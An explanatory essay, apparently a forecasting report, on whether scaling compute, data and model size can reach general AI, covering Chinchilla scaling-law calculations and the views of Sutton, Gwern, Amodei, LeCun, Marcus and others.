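# Forecasting how far scaling data and compute can take AI towards general intelligence

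## What "scaling alone" and "general AI" mean

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Since about 2020, AI companies have improved them in large part by making them bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling will be enough to reach general AI, meaning roughly a system that can do nearly all the thinking work people do. The alternative is that general AI needs a new idea as important as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) or the transformer (the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's language models). In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference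 but would not transform everything. A year later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text and other data, and that further transformative ones should follow as prediction improves.

### Training and compute

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one, averaging about four-fifths of a word. The training program then checks which token came next and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that makes that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

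Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. Training compute (C) is about six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), or C ≈ 6ND. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many, which brings the total to six.

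*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule is accurate enough for almost any purpose here. When Hoffmann's team counted operations in detail for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, their totals were within about 10% of the rule's estimates.

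### What a scaling law predicts

The usual measure of a pretrained model is its loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in an input cuts the loss by the same proportion, so each further reduction of a given size requires a larger increase in the input than the last. Details such as the network's depth or width had little effect within a wide range. They also advised using most extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended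 making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text.

After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann's team reached a different conclusion, that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they built Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio is a rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often have other aims, such as making a small model that is cheaper to run. Meta's Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters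 as Chinchilla but was reportedly trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024).

Hoffmann's team summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

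For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten takes 100 times the compute and reduces the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086, which lowers the loss to about 1.81. The table also shows cases in which only one input grows, and repeats the calculations with constants that other researchers estimated in 2024.

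| Case | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the data | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Ten times both | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.89 |

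The drop from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises only from about 14% to about 16%. But the hundredfold increase removes half of the error above the floor, and no model could remove the error below it. An increase of this size has already happened. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with Filan, Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, put the training of Google's Gemini Ultra at around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of five.

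The 2024 constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. It found that the 2022 fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that the printed constants had lost accuracy in rounding. As printed, the 2022 constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla. The new constants imply about 20, which supports the original practical advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that advice robust. But the new fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, so Chinchilla's estimated distance from perfect prediction falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Both versions also extrapolate a long way, since the largest models in the fit had around 16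 billion parameters and the last row of the table has 700 billion.

Even a perfect fit would predict only loss, and nobody has a reliable way to convert loss into abilities such as proving a theorem or running a project. Pachocki gives losses for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code, a different test from Chinchilla's, so they can't be compared with the figures above. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at those levels. Letting a model reason at length before it answers also raises its abilities a great deal, without changing its pretraining loss.

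### Three readings of "scaling alone"

People who argue about scaling often mean different things by "scaling alone". Sutskever described pretraining as a particular recipe in which developers mix compute and data into a network of a certain size, then increase all three. Definitions of "scaling alone" differ in how much of this recipe a developer may change.

In the strict sense, "scaling alone" means using the same architecture and training method with more parameters, data and compute. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a fair example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) treats it as a disappointing test of larger pretraining. The strict sense excludes OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 because they learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Pure cases are rare. Even Chinchilla differed from Gopher in the procedure that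 updates the parameters, as well as in size and data.

The broad reading also allows reinforcement learning, inference compute (compute spent while a model answers) and small improvements to known methods, so it includes o1 and R1. In Sutskever's account of how developers train such models, the model works through a problem in perhaps thousands of steps and submits a solution, then a grader scores the solution and the score becomes the training signal for every step. The broad reading excludes a different way of learning about the world, such as the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture proposed by the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, in which a network learns to predict an abstract summary of missing input instead of the input itself.

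The widest reading of "scaling alone" includes anything built on deep learning, such as LeCun's architecture, but excludes programs that reason only by hand-written logical rules. It also includes the agents that most people in 2017 expected to lead to general AI, as Jack Clark of Anthropic recalls in Burry, Clark and colleagues, *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* These were networks that start blank and learn by playing games such as StarCraft and Dota 2. This reading makes the case for scaling very hard to refute, because only a break as large as deep learning could count as a paradigm shift. Even the transformer would have counted as more of the same in 2017.

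People disagree about what counts as scaling alone, and tool use is the best example. Many recent systems run code, check their own output with other programs, and work inside software that organises their steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists tool use among the additions that believers in scaling already assume. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead credits much of the recent advance to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, and calls this a vindication of systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. The two camps can therefore agree on every fact about a coding agent and still each treat it as evidence for their own view. Sutskever, asked about new ways to use compute, conceded that whether to call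 them scaling "becomes a little bit ambiguous".

On the strict reading, the years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 count against scaling, but on the broad reading they are among its successes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between the two models, almost three years apart, while the models improved greatly through later training and reasoning.

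### General AI

General AI, or AGI, here means an AI system that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. This excludes manual work. The system only has to exist, so a model that its developer never released could qualify.

Other definitions use different standards, mostly because the people who wrote them want to know different things. An economist interested in growth may look for visible effects on output, which would require wide deployment. Someone worried about loss of control may care more about whether a system pursues its own goals. Definitions also differ in which people they compare AI with. Sarma and colleagues give "most economically valuable work" alongside a much harder standard, the performance of the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A label often doesn't show which standard is meant. The same report uses "high-level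 machine intelligence" both for machines that outperform people at every task and for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, and these could arrive many years apart.

A forecast is hard to interpret unless it is clear what it predicts. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two probabilities are not estimates of whether scaling alone will produce general AI, since AI that does its own research might find the missing idea, if there is one.

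### Continuation and sufficiency

Arguments about scaling tend to conflate two questions that Sarma and colleagues separate. Continuation is whether more scale will keep improving models, and sufficiency is whether those improvements will end in general AI. Sutskever answered the two differently in his remark about a hundredfold increase, which he said would make models better but would still not be enough.

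Much of the evidence bears on either continuation or sufficiency, but not both. A loss curve that keeps falling as the formula predicts supports continuation but is weak evidence for sufficiency, because people on both sides expect it to keep falling for a while. Marcus makes a similar complaint about a well-known chart from the evaluation group METR, which in May 2026 showed models succeeding at software tasks that take people up to sixteen hours. The chart covers only software and sets the bar at a 50% success rate, so a rising line can show steady improvement without showing that it extends to other kinds of work. To test sufficiency, Sarma and colleagues would instead look at whether larger models do well on tasks unlike those they trained on. Continuation can also fail for practical reasons, such as a shortage of data or money, even if sufficiency holds in principle. There may be a compute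 threshold for general AI that is out of reach.

Forecasters need separate estimates for the two questions to know how much to update on new evidence. Suppose one person thinks it 80% likely that scaling will keep improving models for as long as necessary, and 50% likely that general AI follows if it does. Another person puts these probabilities at 50% and 80%. Both therefore give general AI through scaling a 40% chance. If new training runs made it certain that scaling would keep improving models, without changing either person's second estimate, the first person should move to 50% and the second to 80%.

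## The view that scaling is enough

Many critics of scaling accept that it will keep improving models, so its defenders mainly have to argue that it is enough to reach general intelligence. Three arguments have shaped the debate. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued from what it takes to predict text. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that only a few ingredients matter. They mean different things by "scaling alone", and Sutton now expects something else to surpass language models.

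### The historical argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually far outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that methods able to use more of it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

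Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, first in a competition in the 1970s and then across the field. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with networks that learn their own. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped producing gains and held back further progress.

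Sutton's four cases are better evidence about which research programmes win than about general AI. He chose the cases himself, all four are fairly narrow problems, and a list of successes leaves out any problem on which extra computation achieved little. The winning method was also new to its field each time, so the history is also consistent with another new method winning in future. The lesson is broader than even the widest reading of "scaling alone", since it includes the 1997 chess program, in which learning played little part.

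Sutton has since used the bitter lesson to argue against language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he granted that they use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects that systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what happens, will overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding experience afterwards. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but that in practice this has always turned out badly because they get locked into it.

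### Why prediction might be enough

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020 in response to OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once developers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. He attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, which he said expected to invent the parts of a mind one at a time and then scale each of them.

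The mechanism depends on the order in which a model's errors disappear. Gwern measures error in bits per character, the loss per character calculated with a base-2 logarithm. At 8 bits, a model typically gives the correct character a probability of 1 in 256, and each one-bit reduction in loss doubles that probability.

| What the model has learned | Error, in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
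| How often letters and spaces occur | About 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | Just under 3 |
| Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense | About 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| Human performance, for comparison | About 0.7 |

Later gains are small and take a lot of data and compute. Any reader would notice if a model chose at random between "he" and "she" after a woman's name, yet getting every such pronoun right would lower the model's average error by less than 0.02 bits. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead would lower it by less than 0.0001 bits. Gwern claims that removing the last errors takes reasoning, so a model that keeps improving must eventually learn to reason about the things people write about.

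A network could memorise answers instead of learning a general procedure. Gwern argues that more data and training make this less likely, using arithmetic as an example. Tens of thousands of memorised sums may take up no more room than a general procedure for addition, and networks tend to learn such shortcuts first. But the web contains far too many sums to store. With enough data and training, a table of answers becomes too large and still misses cases, so training comes to favour the general procedure, which covers them all.

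The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is about 2.8 bits per token, or roughly 0.6 bits per character if a token averages a little under five characters. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it suggests that a model from 2022 already predicted text about as well as people do on average, and Chinchilla was nowhere near general AI. A model can offset poor predictions on reasoning with good ones on names, dates and stock phrases, because the errors that matter most hardly affect the average. Gwern's condition was that a model match people on every piece of text, which is a much higher standard, and an average loss can't confirm that a model meets it.

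Some algorithms would produce intelligence in theory but need impossibly large computers, and Gwern Branwen worried that text prediction might be one of them. He also raised the possibilities that it would need more text than exists, or that networks would keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 largely persuaded him otherwise. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he called it the crucial test, because such a large increase in scale should have produced an unimpressive model if scaling didn't work. GPT-3's performance is good evidence that scale brought new abilities between GPT-2 and GPT-3, though it can't show how far the pattern extends.

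His position is close to the strict reading, since it relies on scaling up one simple architecture. It doesn't fit that reading fully, because in the 2020 essay he also imagined a model a hundred times larger as the core of an agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, including coding.

### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

When Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, asked in February 2026 what the scaling hypothesis had become, Amodei said that he still held the one he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It says that clever techniques matter very little compared with about seven things:

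1. The amount of raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality of the data and how broad a range it covers.
4. The length of training.
5. An objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward for reaching a goal.
6. Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range.
7. Conditioning, which likewise keeps a very large training run numerically stable.

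Amodei described the last two together, as ways of letting the compute flow smoothly. The hypothesis fits the broad reading because the fifth item includes reinforcement learning, with rewards that may be objective, as in mathematics, or depend on human judgement. The list is also permissive enough that a developer who found a new objective that scaled well could say it confirmed the hypothesis, while a critic could say it was the missing idea.

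Amodei's main new evidence is that reinforcement learning shows the same pattern as pretraining. Companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise log-linearly with the length of training, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. Amodei said Anthropic sees this pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Patel pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, so outsiders have little to check the wider claim against. A rising score on the kind of task a model practises is also weak evidence of improvement on other tasks.

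Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He bases this on an analogy with earlier language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. For example, it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, though it had not been trained on that problem.

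Patel put to Amodei an objection like Sutton's, that a system that could learn as people do wouldn't need special training to use Excel. Amodei agreed that there is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people manage with far fewer, but guessed that it doesn't matter. A network starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already given the human brain much of its structure, so pretraining may correspond to part of evolution as well as part of a person's learning. A trained model can also learn from its context, the text it can take into account at one time. A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought, though he wasn't sure, that training and learning in context might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can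 use a computer as people do.

He was more definite about dates. In 2019 he had given the scaling idea about a 50% chance of being right. In the 2026 interview he gave a 90% chance of having the country of geniuses within ten years. His remaining doubt was partly about disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and partly about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the interview he put the ten-year figure at "99%, 95%" and gave about a 50% chance of it happening in one to three years. Moving from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, so these numbers are better taken as a sign of great confidence than as careful estimates.

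These forecasts are also not probabilities that scaling alone is enough. A person could accept Amodei's 90% and still believe that general AI will need a new idea. Amodei thinks there is a good chance that researchers will solve continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning on the job, within a year or two. He expects to get most of the way without it, but his forecast doesn't depend on doing so.

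### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for sufficiency has four premises:

1. Loss falls predictably as models, data and compute grow.
2. Lower loss has brought broader abilities.
3. No known limit stops this process below the human level.
4. The money for much larger training runs exists.

The evidence for the first claim is strong in controlled experiments and harder to interpret for commercial models. GPT-3 continued the trend that Kaplan's team had found in smaller models. The loss of OpenAI's models was flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits this fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, so scale alone explains only part of it. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact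 of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text for the test.

The second premise has a good record. In Pachocki's account for OpenAI, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and models below 0.8 brought major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove accuracy. A larger problem is that people matched each ability to its loss only after the ability had appeared. The record is a reason to expect more abilities, but general AI requires nearly every ability.

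The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Someone who expects scaling to stall at a useful but limited level can accept the first two as descriptions of the past. The third is also too weak to establish the conclusion, which requires that there be no limit, not just no known one. Gwern supports the premise by arguing that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains, so a large difference in ability may not require a new design. This makes it more plausible that scaling is enough, but brains learn from far less data than AI models do, as Amodei accepts.

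The floor on the loss is another limit. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki cautions that nobody knows where it lies. He expects the loss to fall more slowly near the floor, while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. This is the same as Gwern's point about the last errors. If it is right, a flattening loss curve would not mean that abilities were levelling off, so the third premise would be hard to test with loss alone.

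Money was a minor obstacle in 2020, when GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train by Gwern's estimate, but it is now a serious one even for a company that expects to succeed. Anthropic's annual revenue grew about tenfold a year to $9–10 billion in 2025, and Amodei has to order computing power a year or two before he needs it. He told Patel that if he committed to $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He thinks the large revenues could arrive one to five years after the technology does, though he doubts it would take five. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the second, since only models with new and useful abilities will bring in enough revenue to fund the next increase in scale.

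### Is a regularity enough?

Sarma and colleagues credit scaling laws with "empirical regularity", which is about all that anyone knows of them. They are not laws of nature, and no accepted theory explains why their exponents have the values they do or where the curves would bend.

Defenders can agree that the scaling trends are not laws of nature and still extrapolate them. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, was not a law of nature either, yet the computer industry planned around it for decades. The trends in loss already cover such a wide range that extending them by one or two more orders of magnitude is a fairly modest step. They have also continued despite predictions that they would fail. Gwern had himself thought that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, until GPT-3 passed that size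 with no noticeable change in the trend.

This reply supports the first premise well, but not the second and third, because no formula connects loss to abilities. Gwern wrote in 2020 that he knew of nobody who could say what larger models would learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made much the same remark about OpenAI's chart six years later. Here defenders are extrapolating from a series of surprises. It would be strange if the surprises stopped at once, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular ability, such as learning on the job, will be among the next.

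### Do its defenders profit from it?

Amodei and Pachocki have a reason to sound confident about scaling, because they work for companies that need investors to believe in larger models. As Gwern described in 2020, OpenAI added a for-profit arm because donations could not pay for the scale it wanted.

The order of events counts somewhat in their favour. Amodei wrote his hypothesis down in 2017, years before Anthropic had any revenue, so the belief probably led to the company. But people who doubted scaling had less reason to start companies that depend on it, which makes the heads of those companies a poor sample of informed opinion. Gwern is a better witness. He was an outsider living on about $12,000 a year at the time of the 2024 interview, and donations worth six figures came only afterwards. In the mid-2000s he had thought it was magical thinking to expect that buying enough computers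 would produce the right algorithm.

Sarma and colleagues treat investment as informative because investors lose money when they are wrong. Amodei's spending is a mixed signal, since he buys less compute than his technical forecast seems to justify. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thinks that Anthropic's actions do not fully reflect its optimism, but accepts that a company growing this fast can ruin itself by overextending. Pachocki asks developers in his post to agree on limits to further progress, which suggests that he wants more than to sell scale, although shared limits would also restrict OpenAI's rivals.

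In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within about three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and Patel considers that correct. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic and some other places, but Zvi calls the prediction clearly wrong. Amodei overestimated the speed of progress, as his interests would suggest.

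A financial motive matters most where outsiders can't check a company's claims, as with Anthropic's results across many reinforcement learning tasks. It matters much less for the pretraining formula, which outside researchers have refitted and corrected using published data. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasts come from institutions independent of the companies whose future they predict.

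## The view that new ideas are needed

The case for scaling assumes that no limit will stop progress below the human level. Many researchers think there is such a limit, but they disagree about where it comes from, and some of their arguments conflict. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* reports that 76% of 475 AI researchers surveyed thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. That majority could include researchers who want opposite things done instead.

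The table separates six positions. The sizes are judgements, based on how much of the present recipe each proposal would replace.

| Who | What is missing | Size of the new idea | Readings of "scaling alone" denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Not specified | Unknown, perhaps several ideas | Strict |
| Yann LeCun | A model of the world to plan with | About that of the transformer | Strict and broad |
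| Gary Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Closer to that of deep learning | Strict and broad, perhaps the widest |
| Ilya Sutskever | A way of learning that generalises as people do | At least that of the transformer | Strict and broad |
| Richard Sutton | Lifelong learning from experience | Larger than the transformer, since it replaces pretraining | Strict and broad |
| Demis Hassabis | Perhaps continual learning, memory and planning | One or two ideas like the transformer | None outright, but he leans against the broad |

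### A trend with no guarantee

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote in 2024 that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". Their argument doesn't depend on knowing what is missing. Scaling laws don't predict new abilities, so nothing guarantees that these will keep appearing. Narayanan and Kapoor also leaned towards the view, on evidence they called incomplete, that language models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If so, more data will stop helping once it includes every task that people write about. They added that trends end without warning. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s, largely because manufacturers no longer thought more speed was worth the cost.

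These are good reasons to distrust a confident forecast of general AI, but they don't justify "virtually no chance", because anyone who can't predict which abilities the next increase in scale will bring can't rule many of them out either. The two also wrote a few months before OpenAI released o1 and were thinking mainly of larger models and more text, so they were denying only the strict reading. They even suggested that learning from a model's own attempts, which had worked for Go, might work for writing code. They describe progress towards generality as a ladder with an unknown number of steps left.

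A year later, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, they argued that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that the effects of AI will depend on its gradual spread through society. If they are right, it matters much less whether scaling reaches AGI.

### LeCun on predicting the world

LeCun thinks that a model trained only on text can never reach the human level, whatever its size, because text leaves out most of what people know about the world. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his calculation that a four-year-old has already taken in as much raw data by sight as the largest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000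 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which makes 115 terabytes.

The calculation shows that video is an enormous source of data, but it doesn't show that general AI needs video. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so counting bytes greatly overstates how much the child learns from sight, and children born blind still learn to reason. Developers also no longer train on text alone.

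LeCun's better argument is that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He made this argument in Seoul in October 2026, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A model that has to predict every pixel of a video must guess how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary that can leave out such details.

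JEPA is part of a larger design that LeCun (2022) proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* as a way for machines to learn as efficiently as animals. Five of its six modules handle perception, short-term memory, predicting the world, judging how bad a situation is, and choosing actions. The sixth sets up the others for each task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* notes that all six are assumed to be differentiable, so training can pass corrections back through them as in any neural network. LeCun therefore rejects the strict and broad readings but not the widest.

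Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small JEPA with LeCun as a co-author. An encoder turns each video frame into a short list of numbers, z. A predictor takes that list and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and estimates the list for the next frame, ẑ. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. If it were the only term, the encoder could minimize it by giving every frame the same summary, which the predictor would always get right but which would be useless. Language models don't have this problem, because the correct next token comes from the text, not the network. The second term, R, prevents this collapse by penalizing summaries that, across many frames, don't spread out in a bell curve in every direction. Its weight, λ, is set at 0.1.

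To plan, the program encodes the current view and a picture of the goal. It runs many random sequences of actions through the predictor and measures how far from the goal each would end. It keeps the best sequences, tries variations on them and repeats. After the robot carries out the first few actions, the program takes a new frame and plans again. A language model, by contrast, has no separate component that predicts the result of an action, though a reasoning model can work through possible results in words.

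LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems that rely on a large pretrained vision model. Its success rate at pushing a block into place was 18% higher than the closest earlier method's. The other test tasks were also simple, such as moving between two rooms or handling a cube.

Meta had already tried the approach at a larger scale. It trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, according to *World Models* (2026), a survey. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that after training on another 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, the system could plan how to pick up and move objects in places it had not seen, if people supplied the intermediate goals. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it took about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generated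 pixels took about four minutes.

This is good evidence that predicting summaries is an efficient way to learn about movement, but hardly any evidence about office work, which no JEPA has been shown to do. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls recent planning results "promising yet still limited". LeCun and Randall Balestriero have since claimed, in a study released on 29 October, that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. If that holds up, it would show that what a model trains on and predicts can matter more than its size, but not that language models will stall.

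LeCun also argues that language models are bound to go wrong over long answers. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* explains that errors accumulate exponentially as a model produces one token at a time. If each token carried a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. But this assumes that no mistake can be repaired, and reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. LeCun's own approach has a similar problem. Maes and colleagues found that their model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead, which is why it replans repeatedly.

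In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) describes the argument that followed. Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 car, one that can drive itself anywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. One user answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another that driverless cars already carry passengers.

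The proof doesn't refute LeCun's argument about predictability, since he expects language models to do well at mathematics. But it is strong evidence against the argument about accumulating errors, because a long proof gives many chances for error. His examples of cars and robots matter mainly as evidence that machines learn slowly, since general AI doesn't have to do manual work.

### Marcus on symbols and reliability

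Marcus thinks that neural networks alone will stay unreliable, because they learn from examples without explicit rules. A program that adds two numbers uses a rule with variables, so it works for numbers that nobody has added before. A network has to learn addition from examples, and may be right thousands of times before it fails on a sum worded in an unusual way. Marcus wants to combine networks with the kind of symbols that ordinary programs use.

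Even people who are more hopeful about scaling report failures of this kind. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make elementary mistakes when a question was phrased a certain way, according to Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Gwern would answer that training favours general procedures once there are too many cases to memorise. On that view the mistakes should become rarer with scale, whereas Marcus expects them to persist.

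The main argument against Marcus is the history of the field. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and wrote the answers down as hundreds of if-then rules. As Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out, the rules left out whatever the doctors couldn't put into words. Such rules are the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson. Marcus, however, wants to combine rules with neural networks rather than return to rules alone.

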